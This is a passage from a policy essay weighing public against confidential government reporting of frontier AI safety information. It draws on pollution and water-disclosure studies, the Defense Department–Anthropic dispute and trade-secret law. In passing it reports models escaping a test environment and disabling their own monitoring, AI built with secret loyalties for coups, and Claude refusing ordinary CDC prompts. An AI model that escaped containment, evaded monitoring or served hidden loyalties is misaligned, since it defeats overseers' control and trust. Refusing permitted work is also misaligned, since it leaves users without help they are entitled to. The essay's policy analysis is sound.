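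This reply is more convincing for China than for a criminal group with no spies inside AI companies. Kokotajlo accepts that some bad actors would learn things sooner, and he would still keep model weights away from terrorists. He says he is not confident in his overall view and even less confident in his specific recommendations.

### Evidence from toxic emissions

Governments have long made companies in other industries publish information about the harm they do, and economists have studied the results. One well-known example is the US Toxics Release Inventory. Since 1987, manufacturing plants with at least ten full-time employees have had to report how much they release of any listed chemical they use above a set amount. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures in a database.

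*Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value on the day the agency first released the data, in June 1989, after allowing for normal share-price movements. It also found that journalists were more likely to write about companies that reported more pollution. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose share prices fell most on the day of publication later cut their emissions more than others in their industry. Reported emissions across the country fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994.

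Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, found a flaw in the share-price studies, which are part of the apparent evidence that investors punished polluters and polluters responded. The studies treated each company's share price as separate evidence, even though all the data came out on the same day and other news that day could have moved many of the shares together. When Bui corrected for this in a sample of petroleum companies, the fall in share prices was no longer statistically significant.

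Bui also found that refineries had become much cleaner, but largely as a by-product of ordinary regulation of other pollutants. Nobody had measured toxic releases before 1987, so researchers cannot compare emissions before and after the inventory began. Bui concluded that if publication did reduce emissions, the most likely reason was that state and local governments used the data to regulate more strictly. This would support the argument about legislators more than the one about investors. A confidential federal database might have had the same effect, but only if the EPA had shared it with the states.

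The effect of publishing information also depends on someone passing it on. In *Press and Leaks*, Campa (2012) examined 25,523 plants from 1998 to 2009 and found that a plant's emissions got more press coverage when more newspapers were nearby.

### Evidence from drinking water

A change in the rules for American water utilities allows a closer comparison between telling a regulator and telling the public. Utilities already had to report violations of drinking-water standards to their state. From 1999, they also had to send their customers an annual report listing any violations and the contaminants they had found. Utilities serving at least 10,000 people had to mail the report to every household, while smaller ones only had to make it available.

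Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, used this difference to study 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They estimated that having to mail the reports reduced larger utilities' total violations by 30% to 44%, and their more serious health violations by 40% to 57%. In a later commentary, *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*, they suggested that the utilities reduced violations because they feared a political reaction. Few customers could switch to another supplier, and the utilities had learned nothing new about their own water.

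The national evidence is more mixed. *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2023) used data on 46,900 systems from 1990 to 2001. It matched systems above each size threshold with similar systems below it and compared how their violations changed after the rule took effect. Health violations fell by about 33% among systems that had to publish their reports, for example in a local newspaper, relative to those that only had to provide them on request. The effect lasted for at least the four years studied. But having to mail the reports made no significant further difference in the main analysis, which casts doubt on the earlier explanation of the Massachusetts results.

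Baker and colleagues also found little sign that the effect varied with customers' income, race or politics. They therefore thought political pressure was an unlikely cause, and suggested that utilities had improved their procedures after measuring and reporting their performance. If so, a well-designed confidential report might work just as well. However, the small systems in the comparison group also had to prepare reports, so this requirement can't easily explain why the larger systems improved more.

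Some of the improvement may not have been real. Earlier research had found utilities sampling their water strategically to avoid detecting violations, and Baker and colleagues lacked the records to check for this nationally. The main result also disappeared in one version of the analysis that left out systems with more than 10,000 customers.

### Vague and incomplete reports

Critics of mandatory publication argue that companies will respond by writing less, or by writing so vaguely that nobody can hold them to anything. SB 53 makes this possible. As Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan and Forlini, it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of leaving out risk tiers only because OpenAI had promised to include them.

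Companies may also find it cheaper to break a disclosure law than to comply. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) makes this argument about laws that require developers to describe their training data. An honest description might expose a developer to a copyright or privacy lawsuit that would cost more than the penalty for saying nothing. The paper also argues that California's training-data law, AB 2013, is very hard to monitor because it sets no standard format.

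The best answer to both problems is a law specifying what companies must publish. A water utility can't describe its bacteria problem as "appropriately managed", because its report has to list each contaminant and violation. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) offers a starting point for AI by identifying what developers should report, publicly or to a regulator, about the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of their internal models. With a fixed list, readers could at least see what a company had left out.

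Public documents also make some evasions easier to catch. *Silent Revision* (2026) measures undisclosed changes to developers' safety frameworks, which outsiders can detect by comparing successive public versions. Still, a standard format ensures that companies answer the questions but doesn't make the answers useful. According to the Transparency Policy Project, the water reports improved little over the years in scope, quality or use, despite advice from experts.

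### How far the evidence applies to AI

Water utilities measure contaminants against legal limits, using established tests. AI developers have no agreed way to measure the risk of a catastrophe, and California sets no limit on it. A developer's published risk assessment is therefore more like the early toxic-emissions data, which companies reported themselves and the public had almost no way to verify. Frontier developers are also far too few for the kind of statistical comparison Baker and colleagues made, so it would be hard to tell whether publication was working.

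Market pressure might be stronger in AI than in the water industry, since many customers can switch to another company's model. But bad safety news about an AI model is often evidence that the model is powerful. A company that announces that its model can break into well-defended computer systems may attract customers. Investors could react the same way, and a privately held developer has no daily share price to fall. AI reports can also contain details that would help an attacker, which is rarely a problem with a list of past water violations.

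The closest equivalent in AI to a water violation is a critical safety incident, because both are specific events that a company can count and try to prevent. The water studies therefore offer some support for publishing incident reports. The states keep these reports confidential, and neither Anthropic nor Ball and Kokotajlo proposed making them public.

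## The case for reporting to government in confidence

Supporters of confidential reporting argue that officials can do more with safety information than the public can. Officials can receive details that companies could not publish, act on them, and compare what rival companies tell them. Many supporters also expect companies to be more candid in private.

Most supporters of confidential reporting want it in addition to publication. The Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor of SB 53, argued for both published safety plans and incident reports to the state when it urged California's legislators to pass the bill, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). The Carnegie study by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also supports combining disclosure by companies with checks by government. The disagreement is mostly over what should be published and what should be reported in confidence,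 and whether governments can do what supporters expect of them.

### Details too sensitive to publish

A company has to assume that attackers and competitors will read anything it publishes, so it leaves out whatever would help them. A confidential report can include that information if it is safe with the people who receive it.

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that developers send governments a list of the known security flaws in the software and hardware they use to build their models, with their reasons for using those products anyway. An official could learn a lot from the list about how well a company protects its model weights, but a thief could use it to decide where to break in. They also suggest that developers report which biology papers they kept out of a model's training data. If a company published that information,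 someone trying to make a weapon could use it as a reading list.

This argument depends on the agency being able to keep a secret. An office that held every developer's list of security flaws would be an attractive target for spies. Kolt and colleagues accept that malicious actors could intercept the reports or the intended recipients could misuse them.

### Acting on a report

A member of the public who reads about a dangerous model can complain or stop using it, but officials can warn the people at risk, coordinate a response and, if the law allows, compel the company to answer questions.

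Warnings matter most when a danger is not yet public. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, says that OpenAI's models escaped their test environment in the 2026 Hugging Face breach by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. Many organisations may use the same software. Publishing such a flaw before a fix exists would help attackers, whereas an agency told in confidence could first warn the software's maker and most important users. The AI developer could also warn them itself, but it may not know who is at risk, and it has reasons to delay disclosing its own mistake.

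An investigator with legal powers can require a company to answer questions that its published reports don't cover, and then ask follow-up questions. This matters because, as Arnold and Llerena point out, authorities often won't know which details they need until after a serious event. Their questions about the breach include how hard the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether it had seen similar incidents before. Getting answers can still be slow, as the California Attorney General's complaint about OpenAI's responses to subpoenas suggests.

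### Comparing rival companies

Suppose two companies each see a model disable its own monitoring once. Each might treat the event as a fluke, but an agency that received both reports would have reason to suspect a common cause and could ask other developers to look for it.

Companies already exchange some of this information through the Frontier Model Forum, which reports that this has led to concrete improvements in its members' safety and security. Reporting to an agency would add more on subjects the Forum's sharing agreement does not cover, such as training methods and plans for future models. The agency could also receive information from companies outside the Forum, such as xAI.

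Officials can compare reports only if companies describe similar events in similar ways. California's short reports don't ensure this, since one company might describe the cause of an incident in detail while another leaves it out.

### The responsible-reporting framework

Kolt and colleagues turned these arguments into a design for a reporting system. Three of the paper's ten authors did the work at Google DeepMind. The system would be open to all frontier developers, and governments could either make it compulsory or leave it voluntary. Developers would send different kinds of information to different recipients:

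| Information | Examples | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Current and planned training runs; data, computing power and training methods; current and expected uses | Government only |
| Risks and harms | Safety test results; incidents and near misses; evidence of dangerous capabilities | Government, participating developers and independent experts |
| Mitigations | Safeguards against misuse; security standards; occasions when internal procedures failed | Government, participating developers and independent experts |

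This division does more to protect trade secrets than to contain dangerous information. A developer would tell only the government what data it had used, but would tell its rivals and some academics that its model could help someone make a pathogen. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap, and would let developers restrict information about dangerous capabilities to certain government bodies. The reports would not go to the public, although they would include copies of documents that companies already publish.

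Developers would receive reports only if they filed their own. This gives them a reason to join and stops others from benefiting without contributing.

The independent experts would come from universities and civil society. They would receive roughly the same safety information as the participating developers and advise officials on what to ask for. Kolt and colleagues want people who know a field that government doesn't know well, such as virology, are good at spotting weaknesses, and can keep information secure. With these experts involved, the government would not be the only outsider to know about a danger, but the proposal does not give them a right to publish what they learn.

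The paper leaves open what should trigger a report. Developers could report a fixed number of days before or after releasing a model, or when the model crosses some threshold of capability or risk. The paper also leaves open whether governments should receive reports at different times than other recipients. The state laws' narrow definition of a critical safety incident shows how much these choices matter.

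Companies might hesitate to take part because they fear lawsuits, bad publicity, leaks of trade secrets, or competitors who stay out. Kolt and colleagues suggest removing companies' names from potentially damaging reports before other developers and experts see them, while still telling governments who filed them. In a voluntary system, companies could also pay a deposit and get it back gradually as they reported in good faith.

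A law requiring reports could include a safe harbour to protect companies from legal liability arising from their participation. Kolt and colleagues mention environmental and financial regulation as models but don't specify how far the protection should extend. A narrow safe harbour might stop a court from using a report as evidence against the company that filed it, while a broad one might shield the company from liability for the incident itself, which would leave victims worse off than if the company had never reported. Kolt and colleagues also recommend penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, so they do not intend the protection to cover false reports.

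### Whether to report near misses

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes incident reporting from voluntary information sharing, and would require companies to report only events that meet a specific threshold. Companies would discuss near misses and less serious incidents through voluntary channels, which could include informal briefings to government. The Forum argues that a broad definition of a reportable incident would produce so many reports that officials would miss the serious ones. It also warns that companies will share less with each other if doing so can trigger a legal duty to report.

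Arnold and Llerena draw the opposite conclusion. Because the state laws require so little information in each report, they think legislators could require reports of many more events with little added burden, and require longer reports only for the most serious ones. They would include the theft of a model or a loss of control even if nobody was harmed, and would look for events that are unexpected, show advanced capabilities in areas such as biology, or reveal a failure of safety measures.

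The Forum's members are among the companies that would have to file these reports, so they have an interest in a narrow definition. The Forum's concern about volume is still reasonable, given how many test runs Anthropic alone reviewed after its July 2026 incidents. But few companies train models of this size, and an agency that received too many trivial reports could tighten the definition if it had the power to make rules, as Arnold and Llerena recommend. A more basic problem with voluntary sharing is that a company can choose not to mention an embarrassing near miss.

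The two sides are closer on timing. The Forum warns that short deadlines can produce unreliable reports if companies have to explain the cause before they have investigated it. Arnold and Llerena suggest that a company could file a simple notice first and a fuller report later if reporting quickly would interfere with fixing the problem.

### Reports need a capable recipient

Arnold and Llerena argue that reports burden society and bring it little benefit if they stay with "a state agency with limited authority". They want agencies to have investigative and rulemaking powers, enough expert staff to understand the reports, and help from outside auditors. They also want agencies to share the information with governors, legislators, the federal government and close allies, and criticise state laws that restrict the sharing of internal-use assessments. They say governments should warn vulnerable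 companies and the public where appropriate. Arnold and Llerena also value public discussion, because outside experts did much of the useful analysis of the Hugging Face breach.

The Forum similarly warns that a duty to report incidents does not give anyone the means to respond to them.

Kolt and colleagues say that a government recipient needs information security, technical competence, the resources and legal authority to act, and independence. Their suggested American recipients include the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the National Security Council, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The last two work directly for the President, so it is hard to see how they would be independent.

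### What Cal OES can do

Cal OES has some advantages as a recipient. It leads California's response to major emergencies and had about 1,900 positions in the governor's proposed 2026–27 budget, according to the Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). Developers file their reports through its cybersecurity centre, as Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains. The centre already works to reduce the likelihood and severity of cyberattacks that could damage the state, according to the California Legislature's *California Assembly Bill AB979* (2025). If a developer reported that its model was attacking hospitals, Cal OES would be well placed to warn the hospitals.

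California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) has few people to work out what a report means. The Assembly Budget Committee's *Floor Report of the 2026-27 Budget* (2026) lists two positions and $618,000 a year for the office to set up channels for incident reports and internal-use summaries. That funding began in July 2026, six months after companies had to start reporting.

The team may be small partly because legislators originally planned to send incident reports to the Attorney General. The Senate floor analysis of SB 53 estimated that the state's Department of Justice, which the Attorney General runs, would need eight staff for tasks that included reviewing the reports. Late amendments sent the reports to Cal OES instead, and the Senate budget committee's agenda notes that the bill's cost estimates therefore left out that office's expenses. The Department of Justice still received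 $2.2 million and eight new positions to implement the law, four times as many positions as Cal OES received.

Two people could probably keep up with the paperwork. If ten large developers each filed a summary every three months, the office would receive 40 a year, plus any incident reports. Judging whether the summaries are right is much harder, because it takes expertise in biology, cybersecurity and machine learning. Cal OES can hire people with some of this expertise, and Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie study, has since joined the office.

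Cal OES has a poor record on another complicated technology. It expected to finish upgrading California's 911 system by 2022, but now expects to finish in 2030. The state had spent $456.6 million on the project by March 2026. The Senate committee's staff wrote that Cal OES's earlier updates had omitted or understated significant challenges. The 911 project requires different skills from AI safety, but legislators will also depend on Cal OES for information about AI incidents.

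The office's legal powers are weaker still. SB 53 doesn't expressly allow it to demand companies' full assessments, and doesn't authorise it to order a company to stop using a model. A company with a dangerous model can still comply fully with the Act.

In November 2026, California officials recommended expanding incident reporting, requiring independent testing throughout a model's development and use, and letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Gillian Hadfield, one of Kolt's co-authors, was among the expert advisers. These are still proposals, so the argument that government can act on what it learns depends more on powers California could give its agency than on those the agency has now.

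### New York and the European Union

New York's law gives its agency more authority. According to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*, the new office in the Department of Financial Services will be able to make rules and enforce parts of the law against large developers, while the Attorney General enforces others. Because developers will fund the office, its budget may be easier to protect than Cal OES's, but its expertise will depend on whom it hires.

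The European Union comes closest to what supporters of confidential reporting want. Its AI Office receives full risk assessments and detailed incident reports. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice must also look for incidents in news reports, research papers and databases, and give users a way to report them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The AI Act also gives the European Commission powers, now only a few months old, to demand further documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and require a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market.

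## The case against giving the state exclusive knowledge

Opponents of exclusive state knowledge argue that a government which alone knows about a company's failures gains power over the company. An agency that can act on a confidential report can also offer not to, in return for something it wants. If millions of people use the company's models, the government may gain power over those people too, for example by getting the company to hand over their conversations or change what its models tell them.

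Supporters of this view could accept any of the confidential filings described above, as long as someone outside the government also knew what was in them.

### Threats and selective enforcement

An official can pressure a company when the official has the power to hurt it, is free not to use that power, and won't have to explain the choice to anyone. Most regulatory laws give officials the first two, and exclusive knowledge gives them the third. If an incident is already public, an official can't offer to keep it quiet, and if the agency does nothing, journalists will ask why.

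Suppose a developer tells a state agency that its model has disabled its own monitoring, a few weeks before the developer plans to sell shares to the public. An official could mention that the state hasn't decided whether to sue, then make an unrelated request. The official wouldn't have to say what would happen if the company refused, because news of a lawsuit could cost it far more than the fine, which SB 53 caps at $1 million.

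American officials have used secrets against individuals. In 1964, the FBI sent Martin Luther King Jr. recordings from microphones it had hidden in his hotel rooms, with an anonymous letter that he took as urging him to kill himself. A Senate committee documented the episode in 1976. The FBI got the recordings by spying, so the case is only loosely comparable to a company reporting to a regulator, but it shows that an agency may misuse what it alone knows.

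Officials can also enforce a law against one company and not another. The state laws make this easier because they use vague terms, such as deception that "materially" increases risk. If five developers reported similar incidents and the state sued only the one that had criticised the governor, nobody outside the government could see that it had not sued the other four.

A developer that suspected selective enforcement would also struggle to prove it in court. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), the Supreme Court ruled that criminal defendants who allege selective prosecution must produce some evidence that prosecutors spared similar people before demanding the government's files. A developer would probably face a similar requirement, but the evidence it needed would be in its rivals' confidential reports.

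### Government contracts

Governments buy a lot of AI, so officials can reward a cooperative developer with contracts or punish an uncooperative one by withholding them. They can do this without any secret information, but confidential reports give them a ready excuse to reject a supplier and let them overlook a serious incident at a company they favour.

Joseph Nacchio, a former chief executive of the telephone company Qwest, claimed that something like this had happened to him. In court papers released in 2007, he said that the National Security Agency had asked Qwest in February 2001 to join a programme he thought was illegal, and had withheld a contract after he refused. He made the claim while defending himself against insider trading charges, of which a jury convicted him. The trial judge excluded classified evidence that Nacchio wanted to use. Nacchio had an obvious motive to make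 the claim, and because of the secrecy, outsiders still can't tell whether it was true.

### Early knowledge of what a model can do

Officials who learn of a dangerous capability from a confidential report may want to use it. If a developer reports that an unreleased model can break into most phones, a safety official will want to know how the company will prevent misuse, but an official who wants to monitor political opponents will want access to the model.

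*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how advanced AI could help a small group seize power. Past coups needed the cooperation of many soldiers and civil servants, who could refuse. Advanced AI could do much of their work, so plotters would need fewer people's help. The paper identifies three main dangers: AI systems built to be loyal to an institution's leaders, systems with secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a small group gaining exclusive access to powerful capabilities such as hacking, weapons design and strategic planning.

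The paper recommends giving several independent groups access to the most capable systems, strengthening Congress's oversight of AI projects, and having armed forces buy AI from more than one supplier. These measures would give people who might resist a coup tools similar to those of the people attempting it.

The paper is mainly about access to AI systems, which matters more than access to reports about them. A head of government who reads that a model can break into phones still has to get the model. The argument against exclusive knowledge depends on reports helping officials get that access. Officials can learn from a report what to ask for, and use the company's failures to pressure it into agreeing. Publicly disclosing the capability would warn the people whose phones were at risk, but it would also alert criminals.

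### What courts forbid

Officials often get companies to do what they want by asking informally, a practice known as jawboning. The company then has no order to appeal, and there may be no written record. US courts do limit jawboning when officials use threats to suppress speech.

The leading case is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had created a commission to protect young people from obscene books. The commission sent a wholesale distributor lists of books it found objectionable, thanked him in advance for his cooperation, and reminded him that it had a duty to recommend prosecutions. Police officers then visited to ask what he had done about the lists. The commission had no power to ban the books or punish him, but he stopped selling them. The Supreme Court ruled that this was unconstitutional censorship, because people do not lightly ignore officials' "thinly veiled threats"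 of prosecution.

*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) applied the same principle to a regulator. The National Rifle Association (NRA) alleged that Maria Vullo, then head of New York's Department of Financial Services, met executives of the insurer Lloyd's in 2018, after a mass shooting at a Florida school. According to the NRA, she told them her department would be less interested in pursuing their violations of insurance law if they stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that, if this was true, Vullo had violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to shun it, but they may not use the state's power to punish or suppress its views.

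To distinguish persuasion from coercion, the Court considered the official's wording and tone, her authority over the company, whether the company understood her words as a threat, and whether she mentioned any consequences. New York's AI incident reports will go to a new office in the department that Vullo ran. If an official there offered to overlook a developer's incident if the developer silenced a critic, the developer would have a strong case on all four factors.

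But someone has to bring the case. In both *Bantam Books* and *Vullo*, the company that received the alleged threat gave in, and someone else sued. Four publishers challenged the Rhode Island commission because their books had disappeared from sale, and the NRA sued because it had lost insurers. Both could see that they had been harmed and identify the official responsible.

Secrecy would make government pressure harder to challenge. A developer that wanted to complain about a regulator's threat over a confidential incident would have to reveal the incident, and would then still have to deal with the same regulator. Users whose conversations the company had handed over to the government wouldn't know they had a reason to sue.

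Even people who know about government pressure can find it hard to show that it affected them. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and several social media users sued, claiming that federal officials had pushed platforms to remove posts. They had obtained many of the officials' messages, but the Supreme Court rejected their request for an injunction because they couldn't adequately connect the pressure to how the platforms had treated them.

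The law has other limits. These cases protect speech, so they might not cover a demand for access to a model for surveillance. A victory may also come too late to help. After the Supreme Court's ruling in *Vullo*, a lower court decided in 2025 that Vullo was immune from the NRA's claim for damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

### The Defense Department and Anthropic

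The 2026 dispute between the US Defense Department and Anthropic is a well-documented case of a government pressuring an AI developer. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic in late 2025 to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

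Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026 and gave the company three days to agree. Hegseth said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department's partners or any other agency. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

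Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth also barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including work unrelated to the military. The department made its formal determination on 3 March and then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

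Anthropic challenged the department in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. On 27 August, the California court ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. The court noted that, after 18 months of vetting, the department had given the company a top-secret facility clearance while similar restrictions were already in place. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque, and argued instead that it couldn't trust Anthropic.

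On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two to one. The majority said the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

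Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the department, arguing that the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the department to choose another supplier, which the court agreed it could do, but a weaker reason for telling other companies not to deal with Anthropic on unrelated work.

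Confidential safety filings do not appear to have played any part. According to the California court, the government's entire justification was a four-page memorandum, most of which rested on a claim that Anthropic could still access its models after delivering them. The government later backed away from that claim. Its remaining argument, about trust, relied on Anthropic's statements to the public and the press.

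Government lawyers repeatedly mentioned that in 2025 Claude had refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and the court saw no sign that the agency was dissatisfied. Although the government learned of this as a customer rather than as a regulator, the episode shows how officials can bring up a minor, resolved incident once they are in a dispute with a company.

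Anthropic's candour about its model may also have carried a risk. Amodei had told officials by email that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. When the appeals court heard the case, two judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI helped justify the department's decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Their point applied to AI models in general and was already publicly known. Still, the case might make companies less frank with the government about their models' faults.

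The dispute is therefore good evidence that the US government will put heavy pressure on a developer, but not that it will use confidential safety information to do so. It also shows the value of being able to object in public. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists supporting briefs from employees of OpenAI and Google, retired military officers, 149 former judges, and Dean Ball, Kokotajlo's co-author. If Hegseth had threatened to act on an embarrassing incident that Anthropic had reported in confidence, the company would have had to publicise the incident to get these supporters' help.

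### The power to block a model

Cal OES has little to threaten companies with now, but that may change. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend stronger rules, including a "kill switch" for emergencies, which was part of the bill he vetoed in 2024. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules*, reports that Newsom also asked how to extend incident reporting to a range of events in which developers lose control of their models.

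Recommendations that the Governor of California announced in November would let the state shut down a model in an emergency and require developers to prepare independently checked plans for doing so. The state could also cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input.

These powers would make the state's knowledge much more valuable as leverage. Suppose a model earns its developer $20 million a day. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million, while a ten-day shutdown would cost the developer $200 million. The developer would concede far more to avoid the shutdown than to avoid the fine, and an official with the power to order a shutdown might win those concessions without threatening one.

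Three federal proposals would give similar powers to the Commerce Department. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| Proposal | Who would test models | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models, but set no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Refuse the approval that an advanced model would need before release |
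| SAFE AI Act (draft by Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards, block a release, issue emergency halting orders, and limit how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act would do the most to protect the public from a dangerous model, but it would also give the government the most leverage. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, when perhaps no one else outside the company knew the models existed. The evaluators would work for a department whose head the President appoints and can dismiss. The power to issue emergency orders would take effect almost immediately, while most of the Act's other measures would take effect after 18 months.

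The MONITOR Act would let officials put pressure on companies by delaying approvals. A company that needs approval for each release has a reason to please the officials who grant it, and those officials can delay without issuing a formal refusal that a court could review. The bill's independent testers would know if a model had passed its tests and was still awaiting approval, but they could limit this pressure only if the law let them say so publicly.

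Political influence over government decisions about AI is already a concern. In 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the decision to a struggle among people close to the President, and reports that the government's tests of the models seem to have had little influence on it.

Governments should still be able to stop a dangerous model, such as one that is attacking hospitals. But an official who can shut down a company's main product should have to give reasons that someone else can check.

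### Companies have power too

Supporters of confidential reporting reply that developers already know far more about their models than any regulator does, and that keeping information from the state would leave developers unchecked. CAISI, the main federal testing body, has about $15 million this year, according to Transformer. By comparison, Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Defense Department was worth up to $200 million over two years. Developers also have no legal obligation to listen to CAISI, and regulators this small are more likely to depend on the companies than to bully them.

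Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar further support this reply, because they consider the leaders of AI companies possible plotters alongside politicians and military officers. An executive could have engineers build a model that secretly served the executive's interests. Customers would have little chance of detecting this, but a government with the right to inspect the model might. If legislators abolished confidential reporting out of fear of the state, they would protect the public from possible abuse of AI by officials but give company leaders more freedom to abuse it.

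Secrecy can also make a government more suspicious. According to Lawfare, the Defense Department said it was worried that Anthropic had built undisclosed guardrails into its products. An independent inspector whom both sides trusted might have settled that question before it became a reason to blacklist the company.

This reply is convincing against anyone who would keep safety information from the government altogether. It doesn't justify making the government the only outsider who has it, since the government would still get every report if someone else received a copy. Illinois already requires each incident report to go to two recipients, but both are part of the state government, and the officials in charge of them may belong to the same party.

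## How far trade secrets and information hazards justify withholding

Supporters of all three views accept that companies should keep some safety information from the public, but they disagree about how much. Companies usually justify withholding information by calling it a trade secret, which a rival could use, or an information hazard, which an attacker could use. Some information is only one of these. For example, a cheaper way to train a model may be a valuable secret that no attacker could use. The genetic sequence of smallpox is dangerous, but no company could claim it as a trade secret because scientists published it in the 1990s.

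### What counts as a trade secret

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 treats information as a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also have economic value because other people who could profit from it don't know it and can't easily find it out by proper means. California's definition is similar.

Training methods meet these conditions most easily, since a rival that learned how a company halved its training costs could do the same. A company's security design may also qualify, but the better reason to withhold it is that disclosing it would help thieves.

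Whether companies should be able to withhold how much computing power they have is harder to decide. Belfield notes that disclosing it would give competitors information about a company's costs and its next model's capabilities. The location of a large data centre is harder to keep secret. Belfield argues that a one-gigawatt cluster makes economic sense only for training a frontier model, and that satellite images can often show where its power comes from. A rival can therefore find out much of this by proper means.

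Companies also keep their training data secret. Some of it gives them an advantage, but Belfield mentions an allegation that the secrecy hides copyrighted material that could be evidence in lawsuits. Avoiding a lawsuit is not the kind of economic value that trade-secret law protects.

The fact that an incident happened would rarely qualify as a trade secret. A rival can't build a better model from the news that another company's model escaped a test environment in March. The company might lose customers, but that harm would come from bad publicity. In *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. FDA* (1983), a public records case, a federal appeals court distinguished this kind of harm from harm caused by competitors' use of information.

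Disclosing that a released model has crossed a danger threshold would not reveal a trade secret, since companies already announce this in system cards. Disclosing the same fact about an unreleased model could show rivals how far ahead the company is. The advantage of keeping it secret mostly disappears once the company releases the model.

### Public-records requests for companies' secrets

Americans can request federal documents under the Freedom of Information Act, but one exemption lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The Supreme Court broadened this exemption in 2019. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Agriculture Department how much each shop received in food-stamp payments. Lower courts ordered the department to release the figures because their release would not cause the shops substantial competitive harm, the test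 courts had used since 1974.

The Supreme Court reversed the decision by six votes to three. According to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Court held that commercial information is confidential if its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. An AI developer can easily meet that test by not publishing a document and getting an agency to promise privacy before handing it over.

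The exemption still has limits. Since 2016, agencies have had to show that they reasonably foresee harm from releasing a document. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a federal appeals court ruled that under this exemption the harm must be to the company's commercial or financial interests. The information itself must also be commercial. In *CREW v. Department of Justice* (2023), another appeals court held that information isn't commercial merely because releasing it could have commercial consequences. A bare account of a model disabling its own monitoring might therefore fall outside this exemption, though the agency could try to use another.

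These rulings apply to federal agencies such as CAISI. California, New York and Illinois have their own public-records laws, and their exemptions for AI filings do not require a company to show that a filing is commercial or that releasing it would cause harm.

### When publishing a secret is a taking

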